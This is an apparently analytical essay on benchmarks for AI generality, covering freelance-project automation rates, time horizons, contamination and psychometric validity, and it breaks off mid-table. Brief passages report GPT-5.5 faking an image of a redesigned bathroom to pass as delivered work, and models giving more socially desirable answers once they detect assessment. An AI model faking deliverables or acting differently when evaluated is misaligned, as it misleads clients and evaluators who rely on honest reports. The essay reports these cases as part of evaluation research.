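The Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI can carry out a whole commission. It contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design, audio production and data analysis. The researchers bought most of them from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's delivered work. The projects took freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. The researchers keep 230 of them private to prevent contamination.

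Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, perhaps because most early failures were obvious. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes, and about 18 percent of the AI deliverables had corrupted or unusable files.

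The best system in the original study, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* had reported much higher rates.

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

(The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1 percent.)

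Some of the increase may come from the harness. In the newer tests, each system could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent criticised its work until it improved. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, instead of the usual $50, because it costs more to run. An employer would use such aids too, so the higher rates fairly measure what these systems can do, but they are less useful for judging how much the models improved.

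Scores on the RLI also depend on whether testers count projects or dollars. In the first round, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1 percent of the projects, but Sonnet's successes were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858, out of a possible $143,991. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects but earned only 1.2 percent of the money, so it had succeeded mostly at cheaper work.

The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent from the humans. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and its 3D model was crude. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see this, but AI judges are still poor at operating the software.

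### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the human working time of tasks the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns that the horizon isn't how long an agent can work unattended.

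METR's current suite has 228 tasks, nearly all related to software. METR times engineers as they attempt each task, typically about four times, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For the 29 percent of tasks without a valid measurement, it uses an expert's estimate. The AI then attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results.

METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. In its original form, described by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the probability *p* of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes follows

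ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

Here *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* measures how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50 percent success rate the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. At 80 percent the left side is about 1.39, which gives a shorter horizon.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 20 minutes. These two figures imply that *β* is about 0.95. Extending the same curve to a 99 percent success rate gives a rough estimate of two minutes, so it would be misleading to describe the model simply as able to do an hour's work.

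A model at its 50 percent horizon often reliably completes some tasks and consistently fails others of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result in 83 percent of cases. If success depended only on task length and chance, the figure would be about 60 percent. Employers benefit from this consistency if they can learn which tasks the model does reliably.

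Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. But equal proportional increases in horizon may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

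In 2026 models began to exceed the range that the suite can measure. Its longest tasks take about 30 hours, and METR excludes models with 50 percent horizons above 16 hours from its trend. METR could give only a lower limit of 16 hours for Claude Mythos, from May 2026, the last model on the chart that Nguyen and Fithian reproduce. Adding longer tasks would be expensive, because timing four engineers on a task that takes a working month would use nearly 670 hours of skilled labour, and METR would need many such tasks.

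### Why the results diverge

In late 2025 GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7 percent on the RLI. The two tests used different harnesses, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

| | GDPval | RLI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Digital tasks from 44 occupations | Complete freelance projects | Mostly software |
| Context supplied | Detailed instructions and files | A brief and files | Instructions |
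| Judge | Professionals in the occupation | Three trained evaluators | A program |
| Standard | Compared with a professional's work | Acceptable to a reasonable client | Correct according to the program |
| A recent result | About 71% (December 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) | Beyond the reliable range (May 2026) |

The choice of tasks probably matters most. GDPval includes a great deal of writing and spreadsheet work, while much of the RLI is design, video and 3D modelling. Models did best on RLI projects that mainly involved text, simple images or code. METR's tasks favour AI in another way. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that a program can score all of them, and that such tasks are the easiest to train models on by trial and error.

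Long tasks are not always harder for AI. Success rates fall with task length on METR's suite and on GDPval, but stay flat or rise slightly on the RLI. Today's models can produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they can't reliably transcribe a short piece of music. A time horizon measured on software therefore can't be applied to other work, and the Center for AI Safety has decided not to calculate one for the RLI.

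Both GDPval and the RLI give the system the information it needs for each task, which real clients often fail to do. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42 percent of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. Both tests probably overstate how well a system would do in an office without a proper brief.

The standard for accepting work can change a result as much as the tasks do. On GDPval, a usable report loses if the professional's is better. Graders re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losing entries and rated about 29 percent of them bad or catastrophic. If that sample was typical, about 82 percent of GPT-5's work was at least usable, more than twice its win rate. The RLI's standard is no harsher in this respect, since a client might accept work slightly worse than the freelancer's. The standard therefore can't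 explain why GPT-5 scored so much lower on the RLI, which again suggests that the difference comes from the tasks.

### Tasks and jobs

Even a system that did nearly all of the tasks in a job might not replace anyone. Suppose a small hotel employs a night receptionist whose job consists of ten tasks. An AI system can do nine of them, including taking bookings and answering emails, but it can't help a guest who is ill or locked out. Nobody knows when a guest will need that help, so the hotel still needs a receptionist at the desk all night.

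In an insurance office with ten clerks, however, one person could do the remaining tenth of everyone's job if that work can wait and any clerk can do it. Automating the same 90 percent could then replace nine workers, assuming the amount of work stayed the same.

The system would score zero in both places by Nilsson's method, because it can't do either job completely. It would score 90 percent in both if the measure counted tasks instead. Neither score predicts how many people will lose their jobs, because that also depends on how the work is organised.

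The difference also matters for the charter's definition. Suppose every job has 20 tasks, and the tasks a system can't do are spread randomly across jobs.

| Share of all tasks the system can do | Share of jobs it can do completely |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The system could do most tasks long before it could do most jobs, and the number of jobs it could do would then rise very quickly. In practice, the tasks it can't do would be concentrated in certain jobs, since a system that can't handle objects fails at nearly every physical job but may do well at many desk jobs. It could therefore do a larger share of complete jobs than the table shows for the same share of tasks.

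Counting jobs is a better way to judge generality than counting tasks. A job includes awkward parts that a test designer might leave out, such as a phone call from an angry supplier. GDPval samples tasks from 44 occupations, so it can't show that a system could do any of those occupations. The RLI comes closer because it uses complete projects, but it leaves out work that requires dealing with clients or working in a team.

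Counting the jobs that have disappeared would be a poor substitute for either method. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist also writing for the OECD, points out that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. For example, websites took over much of travel agents' work, although no website could have done a travel agent's job.

People also move to new tasks when machines take over old ones. Hernández-Orallo calls this displacement rather than replacement, and his examples of the new work include setting goals for AI systems and monitoring them. *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelancing that OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand was shifting and that clients were combining skills in new ways. AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. An index based on a fixed list of jobs would miss these changes, but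 continually adding new jobs could leave a system's score unchanged even as the system improved.

### Whether usefulness is evidence of generality

One could object that all these measures assess how useful a system is rather than how general it is. An AI that could only write advertisements, for example, might earn a fortune. Paid work also leaves out much of what people do, such as raising children, learning an instrument for pleasure or making up with a friend.

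Leaving out unpaid activities is a smaller omission than it looks, because people pay nannies, music teachers and mediators to do many of the same things. But the existing tests exclude most such work. GDPval has no tasks that depend on communication between people, and the RLI has no tutoring. Neither includes physical labour, although Nilsson's test does. METR's own definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so this exclusion is a deliberate choice about what AGI means, but a system that passed a test limited to non-physical work would still be unable to do many ordinary jobs.

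The lack of novel tasks is a more serious weakness. Developers could train a system to excel at all 44 occupations in GDPval, and it might still be unable to do a forty-fifth. The charter uses the plural "systems", so a collection of specialised programs might meet its definition without any one of them being general.

Defenders of work-based tests reply that the labour market is the broadest and most consequential test available. The blogger amistrongeryet, in *Beyond the Turing Test*, thinks the key question about AI has changed from whether it can think to whether it can "hold down a job". Mazeika and colleagues argue more convincingly that an AI that automated all current remote work without overfitting (learning only the particular tasks in its training) would probably have many of the general cognitive skills that let people retrain. It could then do new jobs as they arose. Electronic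 calculators, by contrast, took over the work of human calculators but couldn't follow them into the other jobs they could retrain for.

That is persuasive for a system that can do all remote work, because such breadth would be hard to fake with a few specialised skills. It is much weaker for a system that does well on 240 projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, or on tasks from 44 of the 831 occupations for which Patwardhan and colleagues calculated total wages. High scores on these tests would be strong evidence of usefulness but only moderate evidence of generality.

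Testers could strengthen that evidence by keeping entire occupations secret from developers. They might choose a few that developers had no reason to prepare for, or jobs that began after the system's training ended. They could then give the system the same manuals and few weeks of instruction as a new employee. A system that learned most of those jobs as well as the new employees did would have shown that it could retrain.

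Burnell and colleagues see cognitive tests and tests of real work as complementary. Cognitive tests can help explain why a system fails, while tests of real work are better for predicting economic effects and deciding whether to deploy the system.

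## What a test score allows one to infer

A driving examiner watches a learner drive for about 40 minutes and infers that she can drive on other roads. The inference is usually right, because people who can handle the test route can generally handle other ordinary roads. The same inference would be poor for a car programmed to follow only that route.

A high score supports the conclusion that an AI system has general ability only if the test measures the same ability in machines as in people, the score does not come from preparation for the test, the human baseline suits the claim, and success on the tested tasks is evidence of success on others.

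### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that people care whether a model can do mathematics, rather than whether it does well on a particular mathematics benchmark. That ability determines whether the model can file their taxes or teach their children, and a benchmark with good construct validity would measure it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found that gaps in construct validity were common.

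A test that isolates an ability in people may not isolate it in a model. In a memory-span test, a person hears a list of digits and repeats it. This is hard for people because their memory of the first digits fades while they listen to the rest. A language model receives the digits as text, which stays unchanged in its context window, so for the model the test is closer to copying. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that models generally had stronger short-term memory than people, and suggested that this was because the digits don't fade for them. The same models were less accurate than people at sorting cards by a changing rule and at ignoring distracting symbols. A model can also beat people on memory span and still score zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of long-term memory.

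Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted models' scores. A pupil who can work out how many apples Anna has left can do the same for Omar. If changing the names shifts a model's score, the items are measuring something besides arithmetic.

Psychologists can use a test to compare two groups only if it has measurement invariance, which means that members of both groups who have the same ability can expect the same score on each item. A mathematics exam in English lacks it when the groups are native speakers and recent immigrants, because a pupil who misreads the word problems scores lower than an equally good mathematician who doesn't. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers must establish measurement invariance before they interpret a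 machine's score as they would a person's.

The usual check assumes that the score *x* on an item depends on the ability *η* as follows:

*x* = *ν* + *λη* + *ε*.

Here *ν* is how easy the item is to begin with, *λ* (the loading) is how strongly the item depends on the ability, and *ε* is random error. Strong invariance requires *ν* and *λ* to be the same in both groups, and a weaker form requires only *λ* to be the same. An item with a loading of 0.8 in people and 0.1 in models would be a good indicator of the ability in people and almost useless in models.

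Some of the clearest results come from personality questionnaires, for which researchers have large sets of human answers. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the factor loadings in models differed substantially from those in people. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) gave a 300-item questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Agreeing with 33 of the neuroticism items indicates a high level of the trait, while agreeing with the other 27 indicates a low level.

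Suppose a respondent's answers depend on the trait, *θ*, and on a habit of agreeing with whatever the item says, *b*. The average answer is then *θ* + *b* on ordinary items and −*θ* + *b* on reversed ones. If *θ* and *b* are unrelated,

covariance of the two averages = variance of *b* − variance of *θ*.

The two averages should move in opposite directions if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and together if they differ mainly in how readily they agree. *GYROval* (2026) reports correlations between the averages of −0.69 to −0.82 in people and +0.61 to +0.81 in models. If we ignore random error, the habit of agreeing accounts for a share (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance, where *r* is the correlation. That gives about 9 to 16 percent in people and 81 to 90 percent in models, the same ranges *GYROval* reports. The questionnaire therefore measured mostly personality in people but mostly the habit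 of agreeing in models.

Ordinary quality checks can miss this kind of failure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models' answers to another questionnaire could score well on a standard measure of internal consistency but lacked the five-trait structure found in people. It also describes models' answers becoming more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as the questions accumulated and the models detected that they were being assessed. The shift was larger in more capable models.

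These results don't show that ability tests fail in the same way, because a habit of agreeing doesn't raise a score in arithmetic. A simple check for an ability test is whether the items that people find hard are also hard for models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but that the match varies widely between subjects and tests. A pass mark taken from people may therefore be meaningful for one subject and misleading for another, so testers have to check each test separately. *GYROval* notes that the index of social values on which it is based lacks full invariance even between human cultures, so testers shouldn't expect it between people and models.

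### The general factor in people and in AI models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, or general intelligence. Researchers often summarise the pattern with the first principal component, the weighted total of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. In people it typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

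The same analysis became possible for AI once there were enough language models to compare, as *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) explains. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one in newer data.

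| Analysis | AI models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |

The pattern also appears in Danish. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component explained 75 percent of the variance across eight kinds of task. The largest analysis, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark fit best overall.

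The general factor describes differences within a group, so the fact that it explains more of the variance among AI models than among people does not show that the models have more general intelligence. The following invented scores illustrate this.

| Model | Translation | Algebra | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 2 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 3 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 4 |

Every pair of tests has a correlation of 1, and a single factor explains all the variance. Yet the best of the four models succeeds in only 4 negotiations out of 100, so none of them is general. Conversely, a thousand identical systems that could do everything would not differ, so there would be no general factor. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) make the same point about people, calling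 *g* a feature of the population sample and not a measure of any individual's generality.

Even in people, the way abilities correlate across individuals is a poor guide to how they vary within one individual. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 young adults do nine memory and speed tasks on about 100 days over six months. If *g* were a single cause within each person, a good day on one task should have been a good day on the others. The general factor was much weaker within people than between them, and its structure differed from person to person.

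AI models are also an unusual population. Krakauer lists several reasons why their scores would rise together: developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train them on overlapping collections of text, and work toward known benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues add that many leaderboard entries are slightly altered copies of a few original models, so 4,000 entries represent far fewer independent cases. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. That explanation partly overlaps with general ability, because making a model larger may really improve it at many tasks. But it means the factor alone can't show whether the models share a reasoning ability or only the benefits of more parameters and data.

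Krakauer thinks the general factor peaked and then began to break up. It explained 92 percent of the variance in scores on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onward, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. He acknowledges that the later figure is based on four models. The older benchmarks had also become easy for leading models, and correlations are unreliable when scores are bunched near the maximum.

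His other evidence for specialisation is that most correlations between benchmarks turned negative once he removed the general factor, averaging −0.24. Removing the factor would produce much of this effect even without specialisation. When five tests contribute almost equally to the general factor, removing it leaves each model's remaining scores adding up to roughly zero, so a higher score on one test must be offset by lower scores on others. The average correlation must then be close to −1/4. The correlations between particular pairs of tests are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated at 0.59, while the correlation between graduate-level science and school arithmetic fell to −0.80.

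A strong general factor does support some predictions. A tester who knows a model's scores on four of these benchmarks can make a good guess at the fifth. But for the same reason the fifth adds little evidence of breadth. Krakauer measures this with the effective number of dimensions,

*d* = (*λ*₁ + … + *λ*ₖ)² ÷ (*λ*₁² + … + *λ*ₖ²),

where each *λ* is now the variance along one component. Five unrelated tests would give 5. His five benchmarks give about 1.2, so a developer who reports high scores on all of them has supplied much less evidence of generality than the number suggests.

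### Memorised answers and training for the test

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, shows how a widely used score can lose its meaning. By early 2026 the best models scored nearly 80 percent. In February OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some of the tests rejected solutions that worked. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, and it stopped reporting results on the benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith recount the audit in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) as part of their case that AGI is impossible.

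Bad tests lower a model's score by rejecting correct work, and memorised solutions raise it by letting the model pass without doing the work. Subtracting a fixed number of points therefore can't correct for both. The 59.4 percent figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model was failing.

Leading models scored about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a replacement built with private commercial code, while similar models scored more than 70 percent on the older benchmark. The new problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap. Testers could estimate that part by giving both sets of problems to people. Suppose programmers solve 60 percent of the old problems and 40 percent of the new ones, while a model solves 75 percent and 25 percent. Greater difficulty would account for about 20 points of the model's 50-point drop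 and leave 30 points to explain. This estimate assumes that the extra difficulty affects people and the model equally, which is again a question of measurement invariance.

Auditors can also look for contamination directly. In one method, they hide a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Knowledge of the subject is little help in guessing the examiner's exact wording, so a model that reproduces it has probably been trained on the question. Landgrebe and Smith report that some commercial models could do this. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no method consistently reliable across different kinds of contamination, so a model may still be contaminated even if a check finds nothing.

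Developers can raise a score without any leak by choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. If ten versions are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

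Training toward a test is harder to judge, since a model that practises on a million algebra problems does get better at algebra, but its algebra score becomes weaker evidence about its other abilities. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Hardy and colleagues found that training after the initial stage can raise scores on one benchmark while lowering them on another. Information about who submitted a model also explained about 9 percent of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did, although that figure includes differences in training as well as in reporting.

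Held-out tests prevent a model from memorising the exact items, as long as the items stay secret. Refreshed tests, with items written after the model's training ended, do the same and can be published afterwards for others to inspect. Neither prevents training on similar items, and secrecy makes bad marking harder to find. If SWE-bench Verified had been private, outsiders could not have discovered the 82 flawed problems, so a held-out test also needs an independent auditor. With refreshed tests, each new set may also be easier or harder than the last. Repeating some unpublished items from one set to the next lets testers adjust for this.

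Landgrebe and Smith go too far in attributing good benchmark results in general to overlap between the tests and the training data. GPT-6 Astra can't have memorised ARC-AGI-3's private games if they stayed private, although it may well have been trained on similar games.

### Above one median and below another

A claim that a system is "human-level" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans. Depending on the measure, the comparison group may be representative adults, well-educated adults, adults skilled at the task or, in parts of Marcus and Brundage's bet, the very best professionals.

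Suppose each group takes the same contract-drafting test, and a system scores 60. The percentiles below come from invented scores that follow a bell curve.

| Human baseline | Median score | Standard deviation | Percentile of a system scoring 60 | Percentile if it improves to 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative adults | 40 | 15 | 91 | 98 |
| Well-educated adults | 52 | 14 | 72 | 90 |
| Adults skilled at the task | 68 | 10 | 21 | 58 |
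| Top professionals | 82 | 6 | Below 1 | 2 |

With a score of 60, the system is above the median for representative adults and for well-educated adults, but below the median for skilled adults. If it performed this way on most tasks, it would reach the Expert level on DeepMind's grid when compared with representative adults, but only the Emerging level when compared with skilled adults, the group the grid specifies.

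The baseline also affects how large an improvement looks. A gain of 10 points moves the system from the 91st to the 98th percentile of representative adults, but from the 21st to the 58th percentile of skilled adults. Testers who want to track progress should choose a group whose scores are close to the system's.

Representative adults are the right comparison for a claim that a machine can do what people typically can, and skilled adults are the right comparison for a claim that it can do a practitioner's work. But nobody is skilled in every field. A system that matched the median surgeon, translator, accountant and cellist would already have abilities that probably no one person combines. A representative sample avoids this problem because the same people can take every test, and testers can count how many of them match the system on all of the tests.

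Testers also need enough people. If a system is at the median of a population, its percentile in a random sample of *n* people will have a standard error of about 50 ÷ √*n* points. That is 16 points with 10 people and 2.5 with 400. High percentiles require especially large samples, because only one person in a sample of 100 is expected to score above the 99th. Burnell and colleagues mention a stricter rule, that the system must equal the best score in the sample on every faculty, but they note that it's difficult to say how uncertain a maximum is. The best score also tends to rise as testers recruit more people, so the rule would be harder to meet in a larger study.

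### Measuring generality without assuming intelligence

Several of these problems come from treating a score as a sign of an underlying intelligence. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the word "intelligence" covers many things, including learning, planning and efficiency, which helps explain why some researchers called GPT-4 an early form of AGI while Yann LeCun considers current systems less smart than a house cat. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that evaluators do without the concept and measure how widely and reliably a system performs, leaving open whether anything called intelligence explains the performance.

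They separate three assumptions. Generality is the assumption that a system should do well across a wide range of tasks. Stability is the assumption that a fixed set of tasks can stand for the whole range. Realism is the assumption that performance comes from an underlying property of the system. If *f*(*t*) is a system's success on task *t*, from 0 to 1, they define its generality as

*E* = the average of *f*(*t*) over tasks drawn at random from an environment *Q*.

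*Q* is a list of tasks and how often each comes up. The definition doesn't require a permanent list or a theory of the mind. Dhar and colleagues add that models that score high on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't reliably score high on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). This is limited evidence against intelligence tests, because the user votes behind LMArena scores are also an imperfect measure of ability.

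A thought experiment is meant to show that generality doesn't depend on the other two assumptions. Three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot for all three sports and succeeds. The second assumes that handball and badminton are enough, and her robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", but Dhar and colleagues say no finite description of it could satisfy the sports' conflicting demands.

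The example counts against stability but not against realism. Their formal version of realism requires only that some list of numbers describes the system and determines its success on each task. A list of three numbers, one for skill at each sport, would meet that condition. Such a list can be written for any system's results on a finite set of tasks, so realism in this form can't be false. It is more useful to test whether a few numbers are enough to predict success on many tasks, as studies of a general factor try to do.

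Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide important differences, and they borrow a remedy from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, whose example has two agents that each solve 62.5 percent of the items. The first solves the easy items and fails the hard ones. The second is unreliable at every difficulty and fails everything in one subject. The first is more general, and it should receive the maximum rating for generality if it solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it.

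The formula in *On the Measure of a Model* doesn't meet this condition. Let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that a system solves, and *h̄* the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. The paper defines the spread *S* by

*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² *ψ*(*h*) d*h*,

and generality as 1/*S*. The table applies this to three hypothetical systems, and compares it with another formula, 2∫*hψ*(*h*) d*h* − (∫*ψ*(*h*) d*h*)², which does give zero spread to a system that solves everything up to some difficulty.

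| The system solves | *S*² in the paper | Generality, 1/*S* | *S*² with the other formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 1 | 0.083 | 3.46 | 0 |
| Every task up to difficulty 4 | 5.33 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Only tasks between difficulty 3 and 4 | 0.083 | 3.46 | 6 |

The system that solves everything up to difficulty 4 is, by the paper's formula, much less general than one that solves only a quarter of those tasks, even if that quarter includes none of the easy ones. The idea still works once the formula is corrected, but it needs a scale of difficulty. A model that solves graduate physics problems but misreads clocks looks erratic on a human scale, but might look regular on a scale based on other models' failures. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that the choice of scale becomes very important.

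Dhar and colleagues also offer a proof that testing on many tasks gives a more reliable estimate. They conclude that with *n* tasks of *m* items each, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nm*). This would make extra items as valuable as extra tasks, which can't be right when tasks differ. Suppose a system solves every item in half of all tasks and none in the other half, and a tester draws 25 tasks with 1,000 items each. The standard error is 0.5/√25, or 10 percentage points, because the only uncertainty is which tasks the tester draws. The proof's rate would give about 0.3 points. An earlier step in the proof includes an error term that shrinks only with the number of tasks, but the final result omits it.

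Evaluators with a fixed budget should still usually add more kinds of task before they add more items of the same kind. With one task, the tester in this example would report either 0 or 100 percent and be wrong by 50 points. Using 25 tasks cuts the typical error by a factor of five (√25). But the calculation also assumes that evaluators draw the tasks independently from *Q*, and they seldom have a list to draw from.

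Evaluators have the most reason to consider underlying abilities when they want to predict success on a new task. Dhar and colleagues argue that overlapping demands between tasks can explain why scores correlate, without assuming a single intelligence. That is a fair objection to *g* as a thing inside a model, but a description of those demands is itself a theory of abilities, and such theories have been useful. Kearns's model, which separates a language model's size from its abilities, predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the size-based methods he compared it with. Hardy and colleagues found that the relation between model size and raw scores had a reliability of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the relation between size and the general factor had a reliability of 0.97.

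A system's average score over 500 office tasks is good evidence of how it will do on another task drawn from the same list. It is much weaker evidence of whether the system could organise a school trip for 60 children. To judge that, someone has to work out what the trip requires, such as keeping track of allergies and changing the plan when a coach breaks down, and then check whether the system has shown those abilities anywhere.

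## Arguments that no test can certify generality

Some philosophers and mathematicians argue that no test can certify generality, even in principle. A tester who learns that a system can't organise a school trip can add that task to the test, but they argue that such repairs will never be enough. Most of their arguments prove something, but usually too little to establish that conclusion.

### Block's machine with stored answers

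In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass the Turing test without thinking. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block supposed that a large team lists every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, it keeps only the conversations that match all three lines so far, and it repeats this process until the hour is up.

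His argument has four steps:

1. If the ability to pass a conversation test were enough for intelligence, anything with that ability would be intelligent.
2. The machine could pass a test of any fixed length.
3. The machine isn't intelligent, because it only repeats what its programmers thought of.
4. Therefore the ability to pass isn't enough, and it matters how a system produces its answers.

Block defends the third step with a story about a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but the brilliance belongs to the grandmasters. By contrast, Block thinks a machine that could learn and solve problems would deserve the credit for its own answers.

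The obvious objection to Block's table is its size. Block puts the number of meaningful 20-word sentences at 10^15, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's test. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 particles. A smaller table would store only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, but it would still need 10^15 entries for the first question, 10^30 for the second and so on. If each particle held one entry, the table would run out of particles at the sixth question.

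Block replies that his lookup-table machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a good reply for his purpose, but a tester is examining a physical system and wants the best explanation of its answers. No physical system could hold the full table, so the tester can rule out that explanation before asking anything.

A smaller table is harder to rule out. Block suggests combining a modest number of stored conversations with ELIZA's keyword tricks. Such a program might get through a good deal of small talk, since it would only have to do as well as real people, who misread questions and get bored. Testers can defeat it with new items, such as multiplying two random eight-digit numbers, because there are about 8 × 10^15 such pairs. A system that reliably gets these right must be working them out, but it could still be a calculator.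 New items are therefore evidence against stored answers but don't show that a system has many abilities.

Another reply, discussed in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that we should judge the machine unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. For example, a machine built for hour-long tests predictably cannot respond in the sixty-first minute. Block answers that people have limits too, and that nobody could pass a Turing test lasting 500 years.

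Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it. By their standard, a machine that really had a good response to every situation would qualify, even if it only looked up its responses in a table. Block's argument therefore counts against certifying that a machine thinks, but not against certifying what it can do. Testers of ability still have a practical reason to look inside a system, because two systems with the same score may perform very differently on the next task if one has worked out a method and the other has stored the answers.

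### No-free-lunch results

A second argument, from the mathematics of learning, starts from the premise that a general learner should do well on every possible problem. Averaged over all possible problems, however, no learner does better than any other. On this argument, no learner is general, so no test could truthfully certify one as general.

The example of a lamp that is either on or off each day shows why the averages are equal. Two learners observe the lamp for two days and predict its state on the third. One always predicts that it will stay as it was on day 2, and the other always predicts that it will change.

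| Days 1, 2 and 3 | Correct prediction | Weight if all patterns count equally | Weight if lamps usually stay as they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, on, on | Stay | 12.5% | 35% |
| Off, off, off | Stay | 12.5% | 35% |
| On, off, off | Stay | 12.5% | 5% |
| Off, on, on | Stay | 12.5% | 5% |
| On, on, off | Change | 12.5% | 5% |
| Off, off, on | Change | 12.5% | 5% |
| On, off, on | Change | 12.5% | 5% |
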